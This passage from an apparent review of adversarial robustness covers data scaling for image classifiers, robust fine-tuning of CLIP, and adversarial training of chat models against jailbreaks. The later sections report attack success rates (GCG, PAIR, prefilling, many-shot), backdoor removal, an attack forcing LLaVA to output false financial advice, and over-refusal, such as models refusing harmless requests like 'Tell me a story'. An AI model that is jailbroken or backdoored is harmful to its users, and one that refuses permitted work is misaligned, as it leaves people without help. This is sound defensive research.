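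The resulting network had 89.7% clean accuracy and 62.5% accuracy under a PGD attack tuned against it, compared with 84.9% and 55.4% for the released TRADES network. Carmon and colleagues also trained their own TRADES baseline without extra images, which overfitted but reached 84.5% and 54.1% with early stopping. Comparing against this baseline gives the fairest estimate of the gain, which is 5.2 points of clean accuracy and 8.4 points of robust accuracy. Under AutoAttack, RobustBench lists 59.5% for the self-trained network and 53.1% for the released TRADES network.

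The extra images did not improve robustness without an adversarial loss. Ordinary training on the same enlarged set gave 96.4% clean accuracy and 0% under attack. The pseudo-labels also helped. When Carmon and colleagues applied only the TRADES penalty, which needs no labels, to the extra images, the network reached just 83.2% clean accuracy and 56.5% under attack.

They used SVHN, which comes with 531,000 additional labelled images, to measure the harm from wrong pseudo-labels. Adding those images with pseudo-labels raised accuracy under a PGD attack at 4/255 from 75.3% to 86.0%, compared with 86.4% when using the true labels.

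The linear classifier of Schmidt and colleagues, which averages the inputs multiplied by their labels, may explain why a few wrong labels do little damage. If 4% of the labels are wrong, the signal in that average shrinks by 8%, while the noise still averages out as the number of images grows. Irrelevant images are more harmful. If half of the images contain no signal, the signal in the average halves, and it takes four times as many images to get the same robustness. In practice, Carmon and colleagues still found a noticeable gain when half of the extra images were random. Even among the images they selected, many labelled as frogs or deer showed something else.

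In *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019) independently developed nearly the same method. One version combines pseudo-labels with PGD-AT. Another trains the network to match its own current prediction on the clean image, which is held constant during the update. Pseudo-labels worked better on CIFAR-10 when there were many unlabelled images, consistent with Carmon and colleagues' result.

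They also tested how far unlabelled images can replace labelled ones. Supervised training on only 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images reached 32.5% robust accuracy under a 20-step gradient attack. Their method raised this to 54.1% by adding more training images without labels, close to the 55.5% they got with full labels. When they added less carefully selected web images to the whole of CIFAR-10, they improved the best known robust accuracy from 52.6% to 56.3% under a stronger attack. Both groups' records were beaten long ago, but later work kept the basic approach.

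### Photographs of other things

Pseudo-labels require images that belong to the classes in question, which may be hard to find. Lee, Park and colleagues (2021), in *Removing Undesirable Feature Contributions Using Out-of-Distribution Data*, used images that belong to none of them. In their method, out-of-distribution data augmented training or OAT, every such image has the same target, which gives equal probability to each class. For CIFAR-10 that is 0.1 for each of the ten. Half of each batch consists of these images, and the loss is

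$$\max_{\delta} \mathrm{CE}\big(p(x+\delta),\, y\big) + \alpha \max_{\delta'} \mathrm{CE}\big(p(\hat{x}+\delta'),\, u\big)$$

where $x$ is an ordinary training image, $\hat{x}$ is a foreign one and $u$ is the uniform target. The attack on the foreign image tries to make the network confident of any class at all, and training teaches the network to stay undecided.

The argument for training on out-of-distribution images with a target of one half starts from the strong and weak features of Tsipras and colleagues. Such an image lacks the strong feature, such as the shape of a frog, but may contain the same weak textures. If these textures point towards class $+1$, a classifier that relies on them gives $+1$ a probability above one half. Since the target is one half, gradient descent reduces the weight on every feature that contributed. If the textures point towards $-1$, the signs of the features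 and the prediction error both reverse, so the weights still shrink.

In the model of Lee and colleagues, the expected gradient is about $\tfrac12(\eta + \lambda)$ for a weak feature and $\tfrac12\lambda$ for the strong one, where $\eta$ is the weak feature's average strength and $\lambda$ is how far the attack moves a feature. With $\eta = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, each weak weight shrinks three times as fast as the strong one. The strong weight also shrinks, so the ordinary loss on the real classes has to restore it, and $\alpha$ must not be too large.

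The model assumes that foreign images share the weak features of the real classes. Lee and colleagues tested this with house numbers, fashion products and characters from *The Simpsons*, among other sources, and concluded that such features are common to very different kinds of image. Their main results use foreign images from 80 Million Tiny Images:

| Training | CIFAR-10 clean | 100-step PGD | AutoAttack | CIFAR-100 clean | 100-step PGD | AutoAttack |
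|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 87.48% | 49.92% | 48.29% | 61.37% | 24.66% | 22.76% |
| PGD-AT + OAT | 86.63% | 56.77% | 49.98% | 61.54% | 30.02% | 25.36% |
| TRADES | 85.24% | 55.69% | 52.83% | 58.84% | 30.24% | 26.91% |
| TRADES + OAT | 86.76% | 59.66% | 54.63% | 63.07% | 34.23% | 27.83% |

OAT improves AutoAttack accuracy in all four comparisons, but by only 0.9 to 2.6 points, compared with 4.0 to 6.9 points under PGD. Much of the apparent robustness therefore comes from making PGD less effective, as with several other methods that flatten the network's predictions. The gain in clean accuracy with TRADES is more convincing, especially the 4.2 points on CIFAR-100.

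On CIFAR-10, out-of-distribution images raise AutoAttack accuracy by less than a third of the gap between TRADES and the self-trained network. They are a fallback when nobody can collect more images of the right classes. Lee and colleagues report a further gain from combining them with pseudo-labelled images.

### Images from a generative model

A generative model can supply images of the right classes without any new photographs. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (Gowal et al., 2021) trained a generative model on the CIFAR-10 training set, labelled its output with an ordinary classifier, and trained a robust network on the generated and original images together. The paper compared four kinds of generator, and the best was a denoising diffusion probabilistic model (DDPM), an early diffusion model.

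Generated images can help even though the generator is trained on only the same 50,000 photographs as the classifier. One likely reason is that they are new variations rather than copies. With millions of them, a classifier can't lower its loss by memorising each one.

The choice of generator matters. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (Rebuffi et al., 2021) tested three generators and tuned the per-batch ratio of original to generated images separately for each. Only the DDPM images prevented robust overfitting, and by the paper's measurements they were also the closest to the test set.

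In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023), Wang, Pang and colleagues switched to EDM, a newer diffusion model. To build a set of one million images, they generated five million and kept the 20% that an ordinary network classified most confidently. Robust overfitting had nearly disappeared by 500,000 generated images. Adding more brought no significant gain by itself, but longer training helped once there was enough data. Their batches were 30% original and 70% generated images, according to *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023), which found the same ratio best for networks with provable robustness.

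The RobustBench entries for one architecture, WideResNet-70-16, show the progress on CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy is under AutoAttack, in most rows together with one further attack:

| Extra images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| 1 million from DDPM (Rebuffi and colleagues) | 88.54% | 64.20% |
| 100 million from DDPM (Gowal and colleagues) | 88.74% | 66.10% |
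| Real photographs (Rebuffi and colleagues) | 92.23% | 66.56% |
| 50 million from EDM (Wang, Pang and colleagues) | 93.25% | 70.69% |

The first million generated images added seven points of robust accuracy, and increasing the number to 100 million added only two more. Switching to the better generator added another 4.6 points with only 50 million images, and the network trained with those images also did better on both measures than the one trained with extra photographs. The training recipes differ in other ways, so not all of these gains come from the images.

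### A scaling law for images, networks and quality

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) tested the limits of this approach in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. Their largest network, a WideResNet-94-16, reached 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% under AutoAttack. They trained it on 500 million samples drawn from 300 million different generated images, with one original image for every seven generated ones. In April 2026, the network still ranked first on RobustBench.

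To predict the effect of scale, Bartoldson and colleagues trained eight sizes of network on between 5 and 100 million images from seven generators. They measured image quality by FID (Fréchet inception distance), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is zero when the two match. Their generators ranged from 35.5, for a diffusion model stopped after five steps, to 1.65. They then fitted the TRADES loss on attacked test images to a formula with three terms:

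$$L = \frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{9.89\,(1+F)^{-0.28}}{D^{0.23}} + 0.48\,(1+F)^{0.16}$$

Here $N$ is the number of weights in the network, $D$ the number of training images and $F$ their FID. A larger network reduces the first term, more images reduce the second, and only better images reduce the third.

For the record network, $N$ is 366 million, $D$ is 500 million and $F$ is about 1.65, so the three terms of the predicted loss are 0.06, 0.08 and 0.56. Bartoldson and colleagues convert loss to accuracy with the line $1.2575 - 0.7496L$, which gives about 74%. This is close to the real result, although the formula predicts accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack, which is usually about a point higher than accuracy under AutoAttack. The third term, which neither a larger network nor more images can reduce, makes up four fifths of the predicted loss.

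Setting the first two terms to zero gives the highest accuracy that the formula allows for each image quality:

| FID of the training images | Remaining loss | Highest accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 14.26 | 0.74 | 70% |
| 6.79 | 0.67 | 76% |
| 1.65 | 0.56 | 84% |
| 0 (perfect images) | 0.48 | 90% |

So even an unlimited supply of perfect images would leave accuracy at about 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that getting near that limit would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips available in 2024. That is several hundred million times as much computation as the record network took, which was a little over $10^{21}$ operations.

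The formula is more reliable for planning a training run than for predicting the plateau. According to the formula, the network and the number of images should grow at about the same rate, which implies that Wang, Pang and colleagues used too large a network for their data. Bartoldson and colleagues checked this by training a network less than a third of the size on more images, with the same total computation. Its AutoAttack accuracy was 71.59%, compared with 70.69% for the larger network. They also trained a network on generated images alone and reached 71.7%, so the classifier doesn't need to be trained on the original photographs, though the generators were trained on them.

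The predicted plateau depends on extrapolating over many orders of magnitude and on the form of the equation. A second formula, which models poor images differently, limits accuracy to about 87% for perfect images. A third, a simple power law with no minimum loss, predicts no plateau. At $10^{25}$ operations and an FID of 1.76, the simple power law predicts a loss of 0.50, or 88% accuracy, while the other two predict 0.61 and 0.63, or about 80%. The training runs don't extend far enough to show which is right.

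### When an attack really changes the picture

Bartoldson and colleagues looked for independent evidence of a limit by testing whether people could classify the attacked images that their best network got wrong. Under AutoAttack, the network misclassified 2,629 test images, about 630 of which it gets wrong even without an attack. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 labelled all the attacked images, and the three people then labelled the clean versions. The people were on average 25% less accurate on the attacked versions.

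If people correctly labelled the 7,371 images the network got right, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.5%, and GPT-4's would be 85.3%.

The study counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four people gave the original label, or if one gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of those (about 280 images, or 2.8% of the test set), the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class, because the attack had in effect turned the image into a different animal or object. The rest were too unclear to recognise. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.7% to 79.5%.

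This qualifies the usual assumption that a change of 8/255 never alters the right answer. It is consistent with the distances that Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues measured between CIFAR-10 classes, because a person may see a dog in a blurred picture of a horse even when its pixels are far from those of any real dog photograph. The attack used in training can have the same effect. Bartoldson and colleagues show a picture of a horse that looks like either a horse or a dog after ten steps of PGD, so adversarial training sometimes trains the model on a doubtful label.

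The 90.5% human accuracy shows that 100% is the wrong target for this benchmark, but its closeness to the 90% plateau doesn't establish 90% as the limit. The sample was only three researchers from one team, and some of their errors were on pictures that are hard to recognise even without an attack. The attacks also targeted the network rather than the people. A more robust network would face different images, and an attack might have to alter those more convincingly to succeed.

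### Extra images compared with new losses

Some RobustBench entries make it possible to compare the two kinds of improvement. In the first three rows below, both networks are WideResNet-28-10s trained with the same number of generated images, and the main difference is the loss. In the last two rows, the images change:

| Change | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Recipe of Rebuffi and colleagues → HAT, 1 million images | 87.33% → 88.16% | 60.75% → 60.97% |
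| Recipe of Rebuffi and colleagues → squared error from the SCORE paper, 1 million images | 87.33% → 88.61% | 60.75% → 61.04% |
| Recipe of Wang, Pang and colleagues → IKL, 20 million images | 92.44% → 92.16% | 67.31% → 67.73% |
| 1 million DDPM images → 20 million EDM images | 87.33% → 92.44% | 60.75% → 67.31% |
| IKL without extra images → IKL with 20 million | 85.31% → 92.16% | 57.09% → 67.73% |

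The new losses add 0.2 to 0.4 points of AutoAttack accuracy, while the extra images add 6.6 and 10.6. In the last row, the network trained without extra images is the larger one, a WideResNet-34-10, so network size can't explain the gap. HAT and the squared error raise clean accuracy more, by 0.8 and 1.3 points, but these gains are also well below the gains from images.

The comparison somewhat favours extra images, because training on millions of them usually takes many more updates, whereas a new loss can often be tried with nearly the original amount of compute. The loss still matters, since all of these networks used adversarial training, and ordinary self-training on the same kind of data gave 0% robust accuracy.

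### Does more data alone bring robustness?

In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) compared 36 large pretrained networks with training sets of 1.2 million to 22 billion images. They altered ImageNet photographs in six ways: random perturbations, two kinds of geometric mask, pasted objects, common corruptions and changes of artistic style. They measured the attack success rate, the share of correctly classified images that a network misclassifies after the change.

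On average, the success rate fell by 3.2 points for each tenfold increase in training data and by 13.4 points for each tenfold increase in network size. The fitted line for data falls from about 36% at 1.2 million images to 23% at 22 billion, so an 18,000-fold increase cuts the success rate by only about a third. This may overstate the effect of data, because networks trained on more images also tended to be larger and the line doesn't separate the two effects.

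The selection of images seemed to matter more than their number. The largest version of DINOv2, which learned without labels from a curated collection, had the lowest success rate, 10.3%. Two SigLIP networks, trained on about 155 times as much data, had rates close to this but no lower. Most of the CLIP networks, which learned from pictures and captions collected on the web, did worse than the size of their training sets would predict. Zimmerli and colleagues attribute this to the quality of the data.

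These figures aren't comparable with AutoAttack accuracy because the attacks had no access to the networks' gradients and no limit on how much they could change an image. They test resistance to visible alterations instead of worst-case small changes, and a network can do well on one and fail completely on the other. Training on visible alterations didn't give general protection against them either. When Zimmerli and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-50 networks on masked images, the protection extended to new mask shapes but not to new colours.

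## Auxiliary data and targets in adversarial training of vision-language and language models

Training on more data doesn't make a large pretrained model robust to small worst-case perturbations, so developers fine-tune the model on adversarial examples. The fine-tuning set is tiny compared with the pretraining data, and the model can lose abilities that the set doesn't exercise. Auxiliary data and targets are therefore also used here to keep the model close to the original.

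For images, most of this work uses CLIP, a vision-language model trained on 400 million pictures with matching text. CLIP's image encoder and text encoder each turn their input into a vector called an embedding. To classify a picture, the user writes a sentence for each class, such as "A photo of a frog", and picks the class whose sentence embedding has the highest cosine similarity with the picture's embedding. The classification is "zero-shot" when the model was not trained on that data set. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) found in *Robust CLIP* that attacks with a budget of 2/255 reduce the zero-shot accuracy of ordinary CLIP from 73.1% to 0.0%.

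### Four targets for one image encoder

TeCoA, FARE, PMG-AFT and TGA-ZSR fine-tune the image encoder on PGD examples and leave the text encoder unchanged. They are still the usual baselines, for example in *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025).

*Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models* (Mao et al., 2022) introduced TeCoA (text-guided contrastive adversarial training), the simplest of these methods. TeCoA applies a softmax to the similarities between the perturbed image and the class sentences, and its loss is the cross-entropy with the correct class. This is PGD-AT with a fixed last layer made of text embeddings.

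Schlarmann and colleagues point out two weaknesses in TeCoA. When it trains on ImageNet, the only class names in its loss are ImageNet's, so nothing protects distinctions between other classes. The loss also uses cosine similarity, which ignores the length of a vector. Doubling an embedding leaves the loss unchanged, but a larger system that takes the embedding as input would receive an input twice as large.

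Their own method, FARE (fine-tuning for adversarially robust embeddings), uses neither labels nor text. The target for the perturbed picture is the embedding that the original, frozen CLIP gives to the clean picture:

$$\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\lVert \phi(x')-\phi_0(x)\rVert_2^2$$

Here $\phi$ is the encoder being trained and $\phi_0$ is the original. Unlike TRADES, FARE doesn't need a separate term for the clean image, because the clean image is itself one of the permitted inputs $x'$. If the maximum is small, the clean image's embedding has also changed little.

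Schlarmann and colleagues prove that this also preserves zero-shot classification. The cosine between an image's embedding and that of any sentence changes by at most $2/\lVert\phi_0(x)\rVert$ times the distance the image embedding moves. If the original embedding has length 10 and moves by 0.5, no cosine changes by more than 0.1, so the predicted class stays the same if its cosine was more than 0.2 above every other class's.

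*Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduces PMG-AFT (pre-trained model guided adversarial fine-tuning), which keeps the TeCoA loss and adds two KL penalties. One pulls the fine-tuned model's prediction on the perturbed image towards the frozen pre-trained model's prediction on the same perturbed image. The other, as in TRADES, pulls it towards the fine-tuned model's own prediction on the clean image.

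TGA-ZSR (text-guided attention for zero-shot robustness) uses attention maps, which show the parts of a picture that best match the class sentence. *Navigating the Trade-off* (2025), a review, explains that a successful attack often shifts this map to the wrong part of the picture. TGA-ZSR therefore trains the model to keep the original map for both perturbed and clean pictures.

In the table, $p$ stands for class probabilities, $A$ for attention maps and $D$ for the KL divergence. A subscript 0 marks the frozen original model.

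| Method | Loss for the weight update | Frozen model's input | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | $\mathrm{CE}(p(x'), y)$ | None | Yes |
| FARE | $\lVert\phi(x')-\phi_0(x)\rVert^2$ | Clean | No |
| PMG-AFT | $\mathrm{CE}(p(x'), y) + \alpha D(p(x'), p_0(x')) + \beta D(p(x'), p(x))$ | Perturbed | Yes |
| TGA-ZSR | $\mathrm{CE}(p(x'), y) + \alpha\lVert A(x')-A_0(x)\rVert + \beta\lVert A(x)-A_0(x)\rVert$ | Clean | Yes |

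### Zero-shot clean and robust accuracy

*Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet with three of the methods and tested it on 15 other data sets. No method led on both clean and robust accuracy. TGA-ZSR had the highest clean accuracy (62.4%) and the lowest robust accuracy (28.9%), PMG-AFT had the lowest clean accuracy (55.0%) and the highest robust accuracy (33.0%), and FARE was between them on both (58.3% and 31.2%). These robust figures are useful only for ranking the three methods. The rankings may also depend on tuning, since according to *AGFT* (2026), PMG-AFT's default settings, which its developers chose for a smaller data set, may not be the best for ImageNet.

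Schlarmann and colleagues compared FARE with TeCoA under more clearly defined conditions. They fine-tuned ViT-L/14, a large version of CLIP's image encoder, on ImageNet for two epochs, which took about 0.2% of the computation of CLIP's original training. The attack consists of the first two of AutoAttack's four attacks, and the zero-shot columns are averages over 13 data sets:

| Encoder (training budget) | ImageNet, clean | Zero-shot, clean | Zero-shot, 2/255 | Zero-shot, 4/255 |
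|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 74.9% | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA (2/255) | 80.2% | 60.0% | 43.6% | 27.0% |
| FARE (2/255) | 74.2% | 67.0% | 43.1% | 20.5% |
| TeCoA (4/255) | 75.2% | 54.2% | 42.3% | 31.9% |
| FARE (4/255) | 70.4% | 61.1% | 45.9% | 32.4% |

When trained with the same perturbation budget, FARE keeps about seven more points of clean zero-shot accuracy than TeCoA. Its robustness is mixed, and with a training budget of 2/255 it is 6.5 points behind TeCoA under the stronger attack. The most favorable comparison for FARE is between its 4/255 version and TeCoA's 2/255 version. Their clean accuracy is similar, but FARE is 2.3 points more robust to attacks at 2/255 and 5.4 points more robust at 4/255.

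Part of that lead comes from PCAM, a set of medical images with two classes. The FARE encoder trained at 4/255 scores 50.0% on clean PCAM images and 50.2% under both attacks, about what a model would score if it gave nearly every image the same answer. No attack can change a constant answer, so PCAM raises FARE's robust average even though the encoder has no useful robustness on it. Without PCAM, the 5.4-point lead shrinks to 3.1 points, and FARE's half-point lead over TeCoA at equal training budgets disappears.

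Wang and colleagues used a smaller encoder, ViT-B/32, and fine-tuned it on Tiny ImageNet. Their averages cover 16 data sets, one of them Tiny ImageNet itself, and both attacks have a budget of 1/255:

| Training | Clean accuracy | 10-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 59.98% | 17.38% | 1.74% |
| TeCoA | 46.99% | 26.96% | 10.33% |
| PMG-AFT | 55.71% | 31.95% | 17.91% |

PMG-AFT's lead over TeCoA grows under the stronger attack, which is a good sign. But PMG-AFT's accuracy falls 14 points from PGD to the stronger attack, and even the undefended model has 17% accuracy under PGD, so PGD results at this budget considerably overstate robustness.

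When the penalty based on the frozen model's prediction was added to TeCoA, clean accuracy rose from 47.0% to 58.3%, but robust accuracy under PGD rose by only 1.5 points, to 28.4%. Adding the TRADES-like penalty then raised robust accuracy to 32.0% and lowered clean accuracy to 55.7%. Using the frozen model increases training time from TeCoA's 551 seconds per epoch to 849.

A frozen, undefended model is a surprisingly useful teacher on perturbed images. At the start of fine-tuning, the teacher and student are identical, so an attack that fools one fools the other. When Goldblum and colleagues gave the teacher the perturbed image in ordinary distillation, clean and robust accuracy both fell.

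A further test by Wang and colleagues suggests that the choice of input matters. They replaced the KL penalty on predictions with the squared distance between internal features, and average accuracy fell to 38.3% on clean pictures and 22.9% under PGD. FARE also matches features by squared distance and works well, but its target comes from the clean picture. Because the two methods also differ in other ways, running PMG-AFT with the clean picture as the frozen model's input would help isolate the effect of the input.

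### The pictures used for fine-tuning

TeCoA's reported benefit varies widely with the set-up. The original paper reports an average gain in robust accuracy of over 31 points across ImageNet and 15 other data sets. Wang and colleagues re-ran the method and found a gain of 9.6 points under PGD. One likely reason for the difference is that they fine-tuned on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller and less varied training set.

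Adversarial training on ImageNet can lower CLIP's accuracy on other data sets. With a training budget of 2/255, TeCoA raised clean ImageNet accuracy by 5.3 points above the original CLIP, but accuracy on a data set of car models fell from 77.9% to 50.1%. FARE kept 70.5% on the cars. On EuroSAT, a set of satellite photographs, accuracy fell from 62.6% to about 26% with TeCoA and 25% with FARE. FARE trains the encoder to keep its original embeddings only on the training images, and few ImageNet images resemble satellite photographs.

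*Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) therefore changes the data as well as the loss. Its method, AdvFLYP, fine-tunes CLIP on pictures and captions from the web with a contrastive loss, which matches each perturbed picture to its own caption, much as in CLIP's pretraining. The paper compares it with PMG-AFT fine-tuned on ImageNet, using 10-step PGD at 1/255:

| Test images | Original CLIP | PMG-AFT | AdvFLYP |
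|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1.1% | 39.4% | 31.2% |
| Average of four ImageNet variants | 2.9% | 19.7% | 20.6% |

The variants share classes with ImageNet but contain very different kinds of pictures. PMG-AFT leads by eight points on ImageNet but trails by a small margin of one point on the variants, so much of its advantage was specific to its training data. It also beat the original CLIP on clean ImageNet pictures, which the paper takes as a sign that it had partly memorised ImageNet's distribution. Combining richer text descriptions of ImageNet pictures with the contrastive loss also improved on earlier methods, but by less than the web data did.

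*Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) uses a similar adversarial loss to extend this kind of fine-tuning to CLIP's text encoder, which none of the four methods defends. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) leaves the weights unchanged and counters image perturbations at inference time.

### Replacing the encoder inside a larger model

Many systems that answer questions about pictures use CLIP's image encoder with a language model behind it. If a robust encoder gives nearly the same embeddings as the original, a developer can swap it in without retraining anything else. Schlarmann and colleagues tried this with LLaVA-1.5, an open model of this type. The table gives its average score on two captioning and two question-answering tasks:

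| Encoder in LLaVA | Clean | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 76.2 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| TeCoA (4/255) | 55.2 | 33.1 | 24.0 |
| FARE (4/255) | 65.0 | 36.2 | 26.3 |

FARE has a larger advantage here than in zero-shot classification, as expected if embedding length matters to the language model. Replacing the original encoder still lowers the score on clean pictures by 11 points and makes LLaVA more likely to report objects that aren't there. On a test of such errors, the mean score fell from 84.5 with the original encoder to 76.3 with FARE and 72.2 with TeCoA.

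The gain is clearest against an attacker who wants LLaVA to output one exact sentence, such as false financial advice. At 4/255, the attack succeeded in all 150 trials with the original encoder and in none with either encoder trained at that budget. Schlarmann and colleagues ran this attack for 10,000 steps, because a 500-step version was much less successful.

### Perturbing embeddings and activations of a language model

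A chat model can also fail by answering a harmful request that its developers trained it to refuse. Adversarial training on altered text is slow because text consists of separate tokens (words or parts of words), and a program can't follow a gradient from one token to another. R2D2, a method by Mazeika and colleagues that trains on altered text, needs about 2,570 passes through the model for each adversarial example.

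Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, instead perturb the embeddings, which are the vectors that represent tokens inside the model. Like pixel values, these vectors can change by any small amount. Training adds a perturbation to each token's vector, with an $\ell_2$ length of at most 5% to 10% of the average embedding length, depending on the model. Ten gradient steps are enough to find each perturbation, and the training run takes at least 299 times less computation than R2D2.

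Their method is called continuous adversarial training, or CAT. For a harmful request $x$, let $y$ be a refusal and $\hat y$ a harmful answer. Let $u$ be an ordinary request with a helpful answer $v$. Writing $f$ for the probability that the model gives to an answer, the loss is

$$-\log f(y\mid x+\delta)\;+\;\log f(\hat y\mid x+\delta)\;-\;\log f(v\mid u)$$

The perturbation $\delta$ maximizes the probability of the harmful answer. Under this perturbation, the first term trains the model to refuse, and the second trains it to make the harmful answer less likely. The third, called the helpful-data or utility term, uses ordinary conversations without perturbation. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) still describes the method as a combination of an adversarial loss and a utility loss.

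### What the helpful-data term prevents

A made-up example shows why the third term is there. Suppose the model gives the refusal a probability of 0.2, the harmful answer 0.5 and the helpful answer to an ordinary request 0.6. Training could produce a model that refuses only harmful requests or one that refuses everything:

| Model | Refusal | Harmful answer | Helpful answer | First two terms | All three terms |
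|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.92 | 1.43 |
| Refuses harmful requests only | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.6 | −4.50 | −3.99 |
| Refuses everything | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.01 | −4.50 | 0.11 |

The first two terms don't distinguish between the last two models. Mazeika and colleagues saw this problem in practice when they trained without the helpful-data term and got models that gave a generic refusal to every prompt.

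A model can refuse too much even when its training includes the utility term. Xhonneux and colleagues found that R2D2, which includes the term, refused the request "Tell me a story" but answered a politer version. The harmful requests in its training data were mostly commands, so it had partly learned to refuse commands. Their own models also did this to some extent, but CAT refused far less often than R2D2 on 40 harmless requests written in the same style.

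Standard tests can miss this drawback. Researchers usually run knowledge benchmarks such as MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions, without the formatting that marks a conversation with a user. A model that refuses mostly in conversations can therefore score well on MMLU but be of little use as an assistant.

Xhonneux and colleagues also tested a version without helpful data, called CAPO. It replaces the helpful-data term with a comparison to the original model $f_0$:

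$$\Big(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2,\qquad h=\log\frac{f(y\mid x+\delta)}{f_0(y\mid x)}-\log\frac{f(\hat y\mid x+\delta)}{f_0(\hat y\mid x)}$$

The loss is zero at a finite value of $h$ and increases beyond it, so training does not increase $h$ indefinitely. With $\beta = 0.25$ that value is 2, which means the odds of a refusal over the harmful answer are $e^2$, or about 7.4, times what they were in the original model without a perturbation. As this suggests, a smaller $\beta$ gave more robustness and less usefulness.

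On two small models, CAPO reduced scores on common benchmarks no more than CAT did. When trained with CAPO, Phi-3-mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters, resisted every attack in the main evaluation and did better on the harmless requests than it did with CAT. So something else that keeps the model near its starting point can replace the helpful data. But the evaluation used only 40 harmful requests, so even with no failures, the true failure rate could still be around 7%.

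The perturbation is essential to CAPO's robustness gains. Training Gemma, another small model, with CAPO's loss but no perturbation did not improve robustness. Xhonneux and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding perturbations and its loss under GCG, a standard text attack. Their p-value of 0.0075 corresponds to only four models, so the correlation is encouraging but far from conclusive.

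### Latent adversarial training and its cost in refusals

In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) apply perturbations deeper in the model. Latent adversarial training (LAT) changes the activations passed between layers, usually at four evenly spaced layers and only at the positions of the user's prompt. They argue that these activations represent concepts more abstractly than the input does, so resisting perturbations there may cover failures that no one anticipated. As in CAT, the perturbation is chosen to produce a specific harmful answer. An untargeted version, which only pushes the model away from the refusal, did about as well against some attacks and much worse against others.

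Sheshadri and colleagues used the helpful conversations in one of two ways. For Llama-2-7B-chat, they alternated adversarial training with ordinary training on the conversations. For Llama-3-8B, they penalised the KL divergence between the original and new models' predictions on them. The second method generally worked better. It resembles PMG-AFT's use of a frozen model, except that the inputs are unperturbed.

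They measured over-refusal on Llama-2 with harmless requests that GPT-4 had written in the style of the harmful ones:

| Further training of Llama-2-7B-chat | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|
| None | 97.6% |
| Refusal training without perturbations | 93.6% |
| R2D2 | 93.8% |
| Refusal training with perturbed embeddings | 94.4% |
| The same with perturbed activations as well | 96.2% |

Refusal training alone raised the share of harmless requests refused from 2.4% to 6.4%, and adding the two kinds of perturbation lowered it to 3.8%. The perturbations therefore don't appear to cause the over-refusal. The differences between the trained models are small compared with standard errors of 1.6 to 3.5 points over three runs, so the models' ranking could be due to chance.

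On Llama-3 the cost appeared elsewhere. The last four rows give the share of harmful requests on which each automated attack succeeded:

| Measure, Llama-3-8B | Original | Refusal training | With perturbed embeddings and activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU score | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |
| Harmless requests answered | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.8% |
| PAIR attack | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilling attack | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
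| GCG attack | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many-shot attack with GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

Compared with refusal training, the perturbations at least halved every attack's success rate. Refusal training had made the model more vulnerable to PAIR. The model lost 2.6 points on MMLU and was almost as willing to answer harmless requests. Sheshadri and colleagues don't separate the effects of the two kinds of perturbation on Llama-3, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the effect comes from LAT itself.

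They also combined LAT with ordinary data to remove backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model behave harmfully, and to make a model forget dangerous knowledge. LAT succeeded in removing backdoors from all five models, where standard preference training had done little. The forgotten knowledge was still fairly easy to restore even with LAT. Retraining on two examples recovered 59.9% of the lost performance on average, compared with 74.7% without LAT.

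Stronger and more adaptive tests have generally shown that safety-trained language models can still be broken, and Sheshadri and colleagues manually bypassed the safeguards of their own Llama-3 model.

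## Testing the methods under strong attacks

Adversarial logit pairing, GAIRAT and dummy classes all lost their apparent advantage when other researchers attacked them more carefully. In each case, the first attack had failed to find adversarial examples that existed within the perturbation budget. AutoAttack prevents many such errors, but it missed the weakness of dummy classes, so even a good standard test can be too weak for a particular defence.

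### The four attacks in AutoAttack

Croce and Hein trace many of PGD's failures to its fixed step size and its cross-entropy loss. Their replacement, Auto-PGD or APGD, adjusts the step size during the run:

1. Start with a step of twice the budget, so that the attack can cross the whole permitted interval in one move.
2. Take gradient steps with momentum, giving the new step a weight of 75% and the previous move 25%.
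3. Check progress after 22% of the steps and then at shrinking intervals. Halve the step size if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss and the step size have both stayed the same since the last check.
4. After each halving, return to the best point found so far.

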